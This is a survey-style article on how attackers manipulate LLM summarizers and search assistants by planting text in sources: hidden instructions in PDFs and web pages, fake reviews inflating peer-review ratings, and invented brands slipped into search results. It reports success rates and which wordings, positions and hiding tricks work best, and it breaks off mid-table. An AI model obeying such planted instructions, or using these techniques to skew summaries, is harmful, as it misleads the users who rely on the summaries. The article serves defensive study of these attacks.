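# Adversarial robustness of summarization when an attacker controls some of the source material

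## How planted text reaches a summary

Summarizers based on large language models condense product reviews, news stories, web pages, emails and scientific papers into a few paragraphs, usually for someone who will not read the originals. Strangers write much of that material, and some of them want to influence the summary, such as a manufacturer who wants praise or a job applicant who wants a flattering account of a résumé. Researchers study the adversarial robustness of summarization to find out how much such a person can change a summary while controlling only part of what the model reads. Here, a source is one document, review, post or page that a summarizer reads, and planted content is text that an attacker adds to the source material to change the summary.

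Suppose a user asks whether a city park is open today, and the system finds five pages. In three of them, the parks department, a local newspaper and a resident with a blog each report that storm damage has closed the park. The other two are a forum comment and a page on an events site, in which someone selling tickets to a concert there says the park is open. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) give a similar example in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, with three weather warnings and two advertisements for an outdoor amusement park in Paris. They point out that a manipulative source stays in its own slot on a list of search results. A summarizer merges all five pages into one text, so the seller can affect the whole answer.

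### From the sources to the model's input

Sometimes the user supplies the sources, by uploading a file for instance. Otherwise the system has to find them. The usual design, retrieval-augmented generation, converts the query and every document into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), scores each document by how close its vector lies to the query's, and passes the best few to the language model. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the process as

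y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

where D is the collection of documents, q the query, R the retriever, P the system's standing instructions and F the model that writes the summary y. The ticket seller can change only D, so the planted pages have to get past R before they can do anything.

Retrieval is a real obstacle for planted text. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added planted text to 11 standard document collections and asked ordinary questions. The retriever never returned the text unless they had tuned it for retrieval, but it returned tuned text almost every time, so this obstacle does not stop a determined attacker. Most earlier experiments had skipped the retrieval step by assuming that the planted text was already in the model's input. People also write web content professionally so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it, a trade called generative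 engine optimization.

An easier route is to write on a page that search engines already rank highly, because a comment there needs no ranking of its own. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions to three open research agents, programs that run many searches and write a report from the results. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses retrieved were on sites where ordinary users can post, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and the same pages repeatedly appeared for differently worded questions.

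The next step is text extraction, in which a program called an extractor turns the file into text. A language model therefore seldom receives a page as a person sees it. The alternative is to render each page as an image and have a vision model read it, but Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, estimates that extraction costs roughly a hundredth as much. Extracted text is also easier to split and index.

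Text that is invisible on a page can survive extraction because displaying a file and extracting its text are separate processes. Colour, size and overlap affect what a reader sees, but an extractor that collects the characters and discards the styling will pass on white text from a white background like any other text. A visitor to the seller's events page would notice nothing odd. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes several other ways of hiding text with the same effect.

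Software draws the letters of a PDF from one set of data and can extract the characters from another, which supports search, copying and accessibility. The PDF standard does not require the two to match. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) presents 25 test cases that exploit this, and each of the seven commercial services tested let through between 12 and 21 of them. In some cases, a person sees one word and the extractor returns another, so a filter for hidden text has nothing to remove. Reading page images should prevent this, but one web service that resisted the attack on short PDFs let it through on longer ones, apparently because it switched back to extraction.

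The text that software extracts from office files can also differ from what a person sees. Across ten extractors, Li counted 19 kinds of place where the software reads text that a person cannot see, and 12 where it drops text that a person can see. For example, a spreadsheet cell may store 1,000,000 while its number format displays $1,000, and many extractors return the stored figure. At least one of five such attacks misled every one of the eight chat assistants and coding agents tested, and none of the five needed an instruction to the model. The harm is greatest when one person checks the file and another acts on the summary.

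How often planted text on a web page works depends on the format in which the model receives the page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took 100 live web pages containing instructions to AI systems and had 13 models summarize each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML (the page's underlying code) and 0.2% on the raw server response. The researchers attribute the difference to signs in the code that the text was hidden, which are lost when the page is converted to plain text. Failed runs explain part of the difference, since a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly because the pages were too long for the model. Excluding those runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, though this correction is rough because the small models failed most often and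 were also the most likely to follow the instructions.

Extracted text is often too long to use whole, so the system cuts it. Among the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, Co-STORM joins the text of its pages and keeps the first 1,000 words per turn of an internal dialogue, while STORM keeps 4,000. A comment at the end of a long thread can therefore be lost. OmniThink instead splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match each section of the report, so the relevance of planted text matters more than its position. Many systems use only the search engine's snippet of about 25 words and never fetch the full page. Thirteen planted words make up a large share of a snippet, whereas planted text was at most 4% of the full threads that the team tested.

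The system combines the remaining source text with its own instructions in a single input, and the model writes the summary from that input. Khodayari and colleagues note that many applications cannot reliably separate instructions from source material within such an input.

### What the attacker controls

How much the seller can do depends first on where they can publish. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) sorts web pages by who can publish on them. Editorial pages require institutional backing, and commercial listings are open only to sellers, who must follow a fixed format. User-generated pages, such as forums, review sites and wikis, are open to any account holder. In the paper's sample of search results for Chinese product queries, user-generated pages made up 52.4% of first results and 23.2% of the top ten overall. The true shares may be higher, because Luo and Chen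 counted unclassified sites as commercial.

The attacker can usually add text but not delete anyone else's, which Tran and colleagues call insert-only access. Wikis are an exception because editors can also change what others wrote. With email or a shared file, the attacker writes the entire document.

The number of sources matters as well. The seller's two pages look independent, but they are coordinated sources because one person runs both. Honest agreement between the newspaper and the parks department is corroboration only if each learned of the closure separately. If the reporter copied the department's notice, the user has one observation reported twice, and a summarizer may have trouble distinguishing that case from the seller's.

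An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and see the responses, while one with white-box access has the model's internal parameters. Partial knowledge of the system is called grey-box access. Zhang and colleagues assume a weak attacker, who can search the agent's search engine and post a comment but cannot make the engine return the comment. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, assume that the search engine does return the attacker's pages, though the attacker has no access to Wikipedia or government sites. Success rates from these two set-ups measure different things, and white-box results may not carry over to closed commercial services.

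### Three means and four aims

The seller could plant an instruction to the model, such as an order to leave the closure out. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) defines prompt injection as instructions in the content a model processes that cause it to deviate from its intended behaviour.

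A planted claim asserts something, here that the park is open, without instructing the model to do anything. Luo and Chen stress that this leaves few signs for a detector to find, because the text reads like an ordinary post and the model still answers the user's question. The third method is a small change to characters or words. Tran and colleagues, citing Cho and colleagues (2024), report that typing errors alone can disrupt retrieval. Someone who can edit a legitimate page might therefore keep it out of the summary without adding any false statements.

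In one set-up with 44 questions and 13 models, Chen and colleagues found that visible false claims changed the models' recommendations more often than hidden instructions did. Hidden instructions changed the recommendation in 0.3% of cases on average, and false facts hidden in the same places changed it in 2.4%. These two conditions differed only in the wording of the planted text. Three visible pages that agreed with one another changed the recommendation in 24.8% of cases. That figure also reflects the pages' visibility and number, although a single visible page posing as an institution still reached 14.2%.

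An attacker may want to insert a claim (the park is open), remove one (the storm damage), shift the tone (a closure becomes a minor inconvenience) or make the summary useless. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on the web, of which 8,469 were meant to make the model produce garbage and 1,521 to improve or damage a reputation. About 87% were invisible to human visitors. The sites' own operators had written 78% of the instructions, many apparently to deter automated copying of their pages, so the collection contains fewer attempts to mislead readers than its size suggests.

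### Faithfulness and robustness

Researchers call a summary faithful when its sources support everything in it. A summarizer is robust if its output changes little when an attacker alters some of the sources. A summary can easily be faithful even when the summarizer isn't robust. Suppose the user reads that reports conflict on whether the park is open, with three pages for "closed" and two for "open". That is accurate, but it still helps the seller, because without the planted pages the user would have read only that the park is closed. If the system keeps only the top three results and two of them are the seller's, even a faithful summary leaves the user thinking that the park is probably open.

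Reading the sources more closely makes a model reproduce a planted claim more accurately, so it does not help against planted text. Jiang and colleagues observe that research on retrieval-augmented generation has largely tried to improve summaries of a fixed set of sources, which leaves open how those sources got into the set. A system that ignored its sources and answered from memory would resist every planted page, but it could not answer questions about today's events.

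Planted instructions are a partial exception. If the model follows an instruction to leave out the closure, comparing the summary with the five pages will reveal the omission. A planted claim passes the same comparison because it appears in the pages.

When a source contains hidden text, a summary's faithfulness also depends on which version of the source it is compared with. Liu and Ming use the visible page as the standard. They define faithful extracted text as text that adds no material claim the visible page lacks or contradicts, and omits none whose absence would change the answer. A summary can match the extracted text word for word and still include claims the visible page doesn't support and omit claims that would change the answer.

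### Measuring an attack

Exposure occurs when planted content reaches the model that writes the summary. Zhang and colleagues count it slightly earlier, when the search tool returns the text to the agent, so truncation may still remove the text before it reaches the model. They also record citation, when the report cites the page that carries the planted text, and mention, when the report names the thing that the attacker is promoting. With one planted comment and Co-STORM as the agent, exposure occurred in 60.6% of runs and mention in 50.6% of the exposed runs. No report named the invented product or place without exposure, so the mention rate over all runs is the product of these two rates, 30.7%.

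The rate over exposed runs describes how the system treats planted text it has received, while the rate over all runs describes what the attacker can expect to gain. Confusing the two can nearly double or halve the apparent danger. Citation is a separate measure. Co-STORM cited the planted page in every exposed run, but the promoted name appeared in only half of them. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* makes the same distinction in a test on live services.

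That 2026 paper covers 2,100 answers from ten AI-search platforms to questions about ten invented topics. For nine of the topics, at least one answer included a citation or one of the invented details.

The attack success rate is the share of summaries that show the attacker's intended change. It needs a baseline measured without the attack, because a summary may contain the attacker's claim even then. Luo and Chen mostly avoid this problem by using invented brands. Their "fooled rate" is the share of model and product pairs in which the fake name appears in the answer. The name never appeared in 275 checks on unaltered pages. A claim such as "The park is open" might also appear on an honest page, so a test that used it would have to subtract the rate measured without planted pages.

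A yes-or-no count also misses partial effects. Chen and colleagues therefore score how far each answer moves towards the attacker's claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their strongest attack, 15% of the attempts counted as failures still moved the answer by 0.3 or more from the clean baseline. Such scores depend on the judging method. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports a test of 14,560 agent runs in which two judging methods gave similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%) but different rates of partial compliance (2.0% and 7.3%). By the first method, planted content reached the model in another 21.6% of runs without even partial success.

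Defences should also be measured by how much quality they lose on clean input, since a filter could stop every planted page by blocking all pages. With the filter from *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), the share of cases in which a planted page was among the ten given to the model fell from 0.94 to 0.16. On clean input, a standard score of ranking quality fell from 0.660 to 0.658, and the filter wrongly held back about 0.6% of honest results. Whether the filter prevented any successful attacks is unknown, because in a follow-up with 104 planted pages, all of which reached the model's input when the filter was off, the team could not confirm any case in which a model obeyed.

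Experiments, observations, incident reports and proofs each show something different about these attacks. Chen and colleagues ran the same system with and without planted content, which lets researchers attribute the difference to the attack, but only for the models, questions and level of exposure they chose. Observational studies show what people do outside the laboratory. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages. This is a minimum because their keyword search misses unusual wording, and it does not show whether anyone received a changed summary. An incident report, such as one about hidden text in a court filing, establishes that something happened at least once, but not how many attempts failed. A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including untried ones, but none outside them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues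 describe a design that processes each document separately, so a malicious document cannot affect how the model handles the others. It can still distort its own result, so a seller's events page saying that a park is open would still count as one page supporting that claim.

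## Experiments with planted instructions

A summarizer should follow only its user's instructions and treat everything else as material to summarize. Language models cannot reliably keep the two apart because they receive both as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). An instruction inside a PDF to praise the document consists of the same kind of tokens as the user's request to summarize it.

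Developers insert special markers to show where the user's message begins, and they train models to rank instructions by source. But an attacker can imitate a marker in ordinary text. To test this, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, hid an instruction for GPT-4o in two papers, telling it to swap certain letters for look-alikes from another alphabet. With an imitation marker before the instruction, GPT-4o obeyed in 90% of runs on one paper and 95% on the other. Without the marker, the figures were 0% and 5%. The team attributes this to the model treating the marked text as part of the user's request.

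Models that follow instructions well may be more vulnerable to planted ones. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested ten models and found that those that hardly reacted to planted instructions also tended to ignore the required output format. DeepSeek R1, for example, gave ratings that were not on the scale in 70% of its reviews. The correlation rests on few models, though, and there are counterexamples. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, found that GPT-5, which follows complicated requests well, resisted nearly all of their planted instructions, which suggests that a model can learn to follow its user's instructions and still ignore those in a document.

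### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Researchers have measured the effects of planted instructions most thoroughly in peer review. The machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS publish many submissions along with the reviewers' scores, and authors have a clear motive to cheat. In a typical experiment, a model summarizes a paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and rates it, then does the same for a copy with hidden text. The paper is the only document in the input, so the hidden text is almost certain to reach the model, and the success rates below are for runs in which it did.

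In an early experiment, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024, *Are We There Yet?*) added tiny white text after the conclusion of ICLR 2024 submissions, dictating a favourable review to the model reviewing them. The average rating, which a second model estimated from the wording of each review, rose from 5.34 to 7.99 out of 10. The reviews contained 3% of the planted points before the attack and 92% after it. The share of the model's points that human reviewers had also made fell from 53% to 16%. In a simulation, replacing 5% of a conference's reviews with manipulated ones pushed 12% of the papers in the top 30% out of that group.

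Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used the same design two years later in *Beyond Imitation*, with 50 rejected papers and four review systems, three of which Ye and colleagues had also attacked. The simplest of these three makes a single pass over the paper, and planted instructions raised its scores by 2.7 points in 2024 and 2.4 in 2026. For a simulation of several reviewers, the rise was 1.4 points and then 1.7. Only the third system became clearly more resistant, with the rise falling from 2.9 points to 0.7 (or 1.3 by the system's own scores). Teo and colleagues suggest that its final stage helps because it merges several reviews without receiving the planted instruction. The two studies used different papers and scoring methods, so small differences between their results mean little.

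The fourth system, which Teo and colleagues built themselves, had the smallest average rise in its own scores, from 6.44 to 6.70. That average is misleading because the changes had a standard deviation of 1.85, and when the team read the reviews, they found that the planted text had strongly influenced every system. However, their system detected the text in 8 of the 50 cases and usually treated it as a serious ethical violation. Its model receives each page as both text and an image, and the hidden text is missing from the image.

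Collu and colleagues planted instructions in 26 rejected papers and asked GPT-4o to review them. They used four review requests written by researchers and ran each combination of paper and request ten times. The planted text raised the mean rating from 7.93 to 9.79. In smaller tests on two papers, the mean rose from 6.40 to 9.39 with OpenAI's o3 and from 7.23 to 8.19 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Collu's team had tuned its planted text by trial and error. When it tried five instructions that authors had hidden in real preprints, GPT-4o's ratings did not measurably change.

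The largest of these studies, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), found a modest effect when GPT-5-mini reviewed 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. A planted general instruction to be positive raised the mean rating from 6.86 to 7.21. Even without the instruction, the model's mean rating was 1.16 points above the human reviewers' mean of 5.70, a gap more than three times as large as the effect of the attack. Changing the user's own request also had a larger effect than the attack. On the ICLR papers, half of the ratings were 8 under the standard request, but only 7% were when the user asked for the harshest possible reviewer.

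More specific instructions worked more often. When Zhu and colleagues planted an instruction to give the top score, GPT-5-mini gave it in 30% of cases, compared with none without the instruction. An instruction to mention only one weakness also worked in 30% of cases. The older GPT-4o-mini followed these instructions in 57% and 81% of cases, respectively.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much of the same team, tested a wider range of models, 12 in all, on 898 papers. A modified font made the planted instruction look like a harmless copyright notice on the page, but the extracted text contained the instruction. The researchers took the papers that a model had rated below 8 on the clean copy and counted how many reached 8, which they treat as the level for acceptance, on the altered copy. About 67% did with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 71% with Gemini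 3 Flash and 56% with Qwen3.5-9B. Under 2% did with GPT-5.4, and none did with GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 also largely resisted, with between 0% and 8% reaching 8 depending on the conference.

Li and colleagues also report that the models that kept their scores often listed fewer weaknesses. For the GPT-5 family and Claude Haiku 4.5, the number fell in roughly 30% to 40% of the low-scoring papers. The planted text may have softened the reviews without changing the ratings, which would worry anyone who reads only the text. However, the evidence is weak because the number of weaknesses can also fall by chance between runs, and the paper gives conflicting figures on this measure for at least one model.

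### Wording, position and repetition

Li and colleagues systematically varied the text planted in low-scoring ICLR 2023 papers (about 79, judging by their percentages) and tested it on one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Wording had the largest effect. An explicit demand for the top score raised the rating of every paper, while a ban on negative remarks raised the ratings of only 37%. A plain demand for a positive review worked on 85%, but adding the well-known order to disregard earlier instructions reduced this to 73%. This difference of nine papers may be partly chance, but it fits the approach of Collu and colleagues, who avoided contradicting the user and phrased their planted text as an extra preference.

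The effect of a given wording depends on the model. Sahoo and colleagues compared 15 kinds of planted text on 13 models that scored papers out of 35 points. Text disguised by misspellings or by splitting it up added 13 to 14 points with Mistral Small and Gemma 3, two open models, but the misspelled version slightly lowered the score with GPT-5. Invented endorsements often lowered the score too. A false claim that other researchers agreed on the paper's merit reduced it by about four points with Falcon 3 and one point with GPT-5. An attacker who does not know which model will read the document therefore has to guess which wording will work, or plant several versions.

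Planted instructions work best at the start or end of a document. With Gemini 3 Flash, the rating rose for 91% of papers when the instruction was at the end, 73% when it was at the start and 58% when it was in the middle. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5-mini, but much weaker. The model gave an 8 to 62.7% of papers with the instruction on the first page, 61.1% with it on the last page and 59.2% with it in the middle, so the largest gap is about 50 papers out of 1,441. They connect the pattern to earlier findings that models give more weight to the beginning and end of a long input.

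Repeating the instruction made little difference in either experiment. With Gemini 3 Flash, one copy raised the ratings of 58% of papers, and three to nine copies raised the ratings of 47% to 52%. With GPT-5-mini, the mean rating stayed between 7.25 and 7.29 as the number of copies grew from three to nine. Collu and colleagues got a different result with an instruction to mention an irrelevant mathematical theorem, which GPT-4o often ignored. Moving from one copy on the first page to one on every page raised the success rate from 5% to 80% on one paper and from 65% to 88% on another. Copies on every page also cover the start and end of the paper, which may matter more than the number of copies. The instruction was also weak, which left more room for improvement.

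### Why the studies disagree

Four of these studies tested GPT-5-mini, and their results range from no effect to complete control.

| Study | Location of the planted text | Papers counted | Result with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | Start of the user's message, before the paper | 1,000 | Share rated 6 or higher rose from 54% to 100% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Inside the PDF, in several positions | 1,441 | Mean rating rose from 6.86 to 7.21 with a general order |
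| Sahoo and colleagues | Corner of the last page | 50 | Share accepted did not change under any of 15 attacks |
| Li and colleagues | Start of the paper | Only those first rated below 8 | 7% to 8% reached a rating of 8 |

The location of Keuper's planted sentence probably explains much of his result. The sentence opened the user's message and read like a remark a user might make about an attached paper, so GPT-5-mini had little evidence that the paper's author wrote it. The experiment shows how readily models follow a hint about the expected verdict, but it is a poor estimate of how much an author can influence them with text inside a PDF. Keuper also counted a borderline acceptance as a success, so a move from 5 to 6 was enough, whereas Li and colleagues required an 8.

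The way a tool reads the file can also change the result. Keuper checked several tools and found that ChatGPT and two common text extractors passed on white or tiny text, but Google's Gemini web service did not. Collu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash did read their hidden text.

Tests that try to raise a model's ratings understate the effect of planted instructions when those ratings are already inflated. In Keuper's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 94% of unaltered papers as acceptable, while only 43% of the human reviewers' ratings were that high. A positive instruction raised the model's figure to 100%, an increase of only six percentage points. An instruction that called the paper bad and asked for low scores lowered it to 0%. The positive instruction alone would make the model seem almost immune. Collu and colleagues' test of instructions from real preprints has the same problem,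 because GPT-4o already gave the two papers ratings of about 8.

Studies that select low-scoring papers avoid this ceiling, but they test each model on a different set of papers. At ICLR 2025, the planted instruction led Gemini 2.5 Flash to raise 65% of its low-scoring papers to 8 or more, while GPT-4o-mini raised only 26%. However, Gemini had rated only 14% of all the papers below 8, compared with 60% for GPT-4o-mini. As a share of all papers, the instruction therefore lifted about 9% to 8 or more with Gemini and 15% with GPT-4o-mini, which reverses their order. Some of the sets are also very small. Llama 3.3 rated about eight papers from that conference below 8, so the attack's success rate of 37.5% represents three papers.

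Models still differ after these corrections. Within single studies, where the design is constant, OpenAI's newer models resisted much better than GPT-4o-mini. Sahoo and colleagues likewise found large shifts in several open models, with Mistral Small changing its decision on up to 86% of papers. Among commercial models, acceptance did not change with GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini and rose by at most 2%, or one paper out of 50, with Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models are not always safer, though. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released about a year before 3.1 Flash-Lite. Size is also a poor guide, since Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters resisted most of the attacks that succeeded against Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

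### From ratings to summaries

A rating is probably easier to manipulate than a summary. Nothing in a paper determines whether it deserves a 6 or an 8, so a slight influence can change the rating, whereas most sentences of a summary have to correspond to something in the text. Keuper provides the most direct comparison because the models he tested wrote both a summary and a rating. He converted the summaries into vectors and measured their distance from human reviewers' summaries of the same papers. The planted instructions hardly changed this distance, even where they moved the share of accepted papers to 100% or 0%.

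This is only partly reassuring. Keuper planted instructions to give high or low scores and to emphasize strengths or weaknesses, but none to change the summary. The measure is also coarse. Two summaries of the same paper are close because they share a subject, and a summary that omitted one serious limitation might be no further from the human-written ones.

Results for the written parts of reviews suggest that what the planted instruction asks for matters more than the kind of text. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a general instruction to be positive left the topics of the strengths and weaknesses almost unchanged, but an instruction to list a single weakness removed the others in 30% of reviews by GPT-5-mini. A product summary that mentions only one complaint out of ten would mislead its reader in the same way, and it would have no score that might make the reader suspicious. Ye and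 colleagues showed that a model can also adopt planted content wholesale when the attacker supplies the points to make.

Collu and colleagues also attacked ChatPDF, a commercial service that uses its own extractor and automatically writes a short summary of each uploaded file. Without knowing the service's standing instructions, they uploaded two altered papers three times each for every type of planted text. Text that diverted the model to an unrelated safety concern prevented the usual summary, and the instruction to mention an irrelevant theorem worked in five of six trials. The trials were few and the service's models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results show that the task of summarizing does not in itself protect a model from planted instructions.

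### Search assistants and web pages

Attacks on assistants that read several competing sources predate most of the peer-review experiments. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) describes attacks from 2024 on Bing Copilot and Perplexity, which search the web and write an answer. The researchers call these preference manipulation attacks because the planted text makes the model favour the attacker's product over its competitors. They put up 50 web pages for invented products and asked the assistants for recommendations. Bing Copilot recommended an invented camera in 34.0% of answers without planted text and in 59.4% with it, while real cameras from established brands stayed at 57.9%.

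These rates are for pages the assistant had been told to look for. The invented pages ranked too low to appear in an ordinary search, so the researchers named their own website in the question. In a separate test, they placed an instruction on their group's GitHub page, which already ranked among the top five results for the group's name. The instruction affected Bing Copilot, Perplexity and GPT-4o, and the first two often failed to cite the group's main website.

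The instruction does not have to be on the page it promotes. Nestaas and colleagues planted text on one page telling the assistant to cite only an invented newspaper, which had its own page. With Bing, this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for text on the promoted page itself. In 80% of the successful cases, the answer did not mention the page with the instruction, so a user who checked the citations would not have found it. The attack worked best when that page was the last search result in the model's input, much as planted text in papers worked best at the end.

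A seller gains by planting an instruction when no other seller has, and usually still gains when the others have. But when every seller plants one, every product is recommended less often than if none had. The researchers compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Claude 3 Opus, running in Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything after reading several pages with planted instructions.

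Microsoft added protections to Bing after the team reported the attacks in March 2024, so these figures describe systems that have since changed. The tests described earlier, by Khodayari and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, found much lower average rates for instructions on web pages, all below 4%. Better training may be part of the reason, but the kind of planted text also differed. Khodayari and colleagues used instructions as they found them on the web, and most of these were not tuned to any model. The peer-review benchmark also used a simple instruction, and that instruction still raised most low ratings with a Gemini model from May 2026. A particular summarizer can therefore be at high risk even when the average rate over many models and pages is low.

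Attacks on Bing sometimes succeeded by only greeting the assistant and praising the product, with no instruction to recommend it. Planted text also worked better when it closely matched the user's question. The attacker's camera was then the only product in 36% of answers, compared with 0% to 9% otherwise. Nestaas and colleagues conclude that assistants might remain open to manipulation even with a successful defence against planted instructions, and that the boundary between manipulative text and ordinary marketing is hard to draw.

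## Experiments with planted claims that look ordinary

A planted claim contains no instructions, so training a model to ignore instructions in its sources does not protect against it. The model has to judge whether the claim is true, often with only the other pages as evidence. Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well models do this when the claim promotes a product or business that does not exist. In FORGE, Luo and Chen write an invented brand into the search results that a model reads. In WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), Zhang and colleagues add a sentence to a forum page that research agents often retrieve. Every FORGE run counts as exposed because the altered pages are already in the model's input, whereas WARP also measures how often the planted text reaches the input.

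### An invented brand in real search results

Luo and Chen picked 225 kinds of product and service in 15 categories, including phones, skincare and restaurants in Shenzhen. For each one, they searched the web in Chinese and saved the first ten usable pages. They then found the most prominent real brand on each of the top three pages and replaced its name with an invented one. They left the rest of each page unchanged, so any praise for the real brand now applied to the invented one. They gave the ten pages to 12 models and asked for recommendations, usually five.

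The invented brand appeared in 1,154 of the 2,700 answers, or 42.7%. The rate ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral 3, a small open model. Nearly all of the 1,154 answers recommended the brand rather than just mentioning it, and 57% put it first.

Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand in 40.4% of answers, three times as often as the smaller Gemini model, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in nearly half. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, recommended it less often than those three, in 31.1% of answers. The order of the models also depends on the language. When Luo and Chen repeated the test with 30 products and English pages, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented brand in 60% of answers, compared with 22% in the matching Chinese categories, while GPT-5.4's rate hardly changed.

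### The first result and the number of pages

A single altered page was sometimes enough to make a model recommend an invented brand, but mostly when it was the first search result. Luo and Chen tested this with six open models and 45 digital products. When only the first page was altered, the two most vulnerable models recommended the invented brand in 27% of answers and the other four in 2% to 11%. When only a lower page was altered, the six models averaged between 1% and 4%, although the two most vulnerable still reached 11% and 13% when that page came third. Digital products were the hardest to fake in the main test, so the 27% figure may be too low for other products.

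In the peer-review experiments, planted instructions also worked well at the end of a document. But a seller who plants only a claim seems to need the top position, which user-generated pages occupied more often than any other in Luo and Chen's sample.

Altering several pages together had more effect than the sum of altering each one alone. On average, the invented brand appeared in 13% of answers when only the first page was altered, 2% when only the second was and 4% when only the third was. When all three were altered, it appeared in 36%, almost twice the sum. The models apparently treated the repeated name as corroboration, although a single attacker would have altered all three pages. With all ten pages altered, the brand appeared in 44% to 100% of answers, depending on the model.

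### Why restaurants are easier to fake than phones

The fooled rate was 81.7% for restaurants, about 60% for personal services and for dietary supplements, and only 22.8% for phones and computers. Luo and Chen attribute the difference to what the models already know. To test this, they asked the six open models for recommendations without giving them any pages, and compared the brands that each pair of models named. For two lists of brands A and B, the overlap is

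J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either. The more the models agreed about a category, the lower its fooled rate was (a correlation of −0.65 over the 15 categories). A model that knows the leading phone makers has some basis for rejecting an unknown one, but few models know the restaurants of one city well.

Another possible explanation is the number of different brands in the pages. When a market has a few large brands, several of the ten pages feature the same one, but in a fragmented market almost every page features a different brand, so an invented name on three pages easily becomes the most common. The ten pages featured an average of 6.8 different brands for phones and computers and 9.5 for skincare, where the fooled rate was 56.7%. In a further analysis of four models, the number of different brands in a category's pages predicted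 the fooled rate better than any other single measure, including how closely a model's own recommendations matched those of the other models. Restaurants may therefore be easy to fake partly because no real competitor appears on several pages.

### Reasoning and invented popularity

Reasoning before answering made two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, more vulnerable. Luo and Chen ran each model on all 225 products with reasoning turned on and off. Qwen recommended the invented brand in 56.9% of answers with reasoning and 38.7% without it. GLM's figures were 80.4% and 71.6%. Qwen recommended the brand only with reasoning for 53 products and only without it for 12, so the direction of the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

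The size of the effect is less certain. In the main evaluation, which used the same products and also recorded the models' reasoning, Qwen's fooled rate was 45.8% and GLM's was 73.3%. Both rates are well below those with reasoning in the paired test, and GLM's is close to its rate without reasoning. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The paired test did not include larger models, so the result may not apply to them.

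More reasoning is not always worse, either. One of the six open models wrote a median of 7,983 characters of reasoning when it mentioned the invented brand without recommending it, compared with 1,360 when it recommended the brand. Luo and Chen conclude that brief reasoning draws a model into the planted material and that only long scrutiny leads it to reject the brand. Doubt could also cause the longer reasoning, since a model that has found a reason to doubt has more to write about.

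Some answers gave the false impression that the invented brand was widely recommended. Asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that technical forums often recommended an invented brand called Langyu and that it had survived several drops in tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro praised the same brand's reputation and value for money. None of the three altered pages contained these statements. Luo and Chen did not check the two answers against the other seven pages, so the models may have taken the praise from there, where it would have described real brands. Phrases like those in the two answers, from a list of 14, were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers that recommended the invented brand as in those that did not.

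### What a real attacker could change

FORGE's main attack is a name swap that deletes the real brand from the page. Someone who can only post a comment cannot do this, so Luo and Chen tried two other attacks on 75 of the products, again altering the top three pages. In one, they inserted a promotional paragraph of 120 to 180 Chinese characters in the middle of each page and left the real brands in place. The average fooled rate over the 12 models was 25%, compared with 38% for the name swap on the same products. In the other, they replaced the whole text of each page with an invented review, and the rate rose to 78%.

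The inserted paragraph better indicates what a commenter could achieve, and the invented review better indicates what someone could achieve with their own pages, if those pages reach the top three. For many models, the headline rate, which ranges from 13.3% to 73.8%, falls between the rates for these two cases. Results vary widely between models. The inserted paragraph never worked on GPT-5.4 and worked in only 3% of cases on o4-mini. It worked in 68% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61% on Claude Opus 4.7, more often than the name swap did on either model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that recommended the brand less often after reading invented reviews (24%) than after the name swap (47%).

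### Four defences and their costs

Luo and Chen tested four defences against the name swap. They added a scepticism prompt to the system's standing instructions so that the model would distrust unfamiliar brands. Two filters removed suspicious brands from finished answers, and credibility re-ranking changed the order of the pages before the model read them.

| Defence | Rule | Effect on the invented brand | Cost |
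|---|---|---|---|
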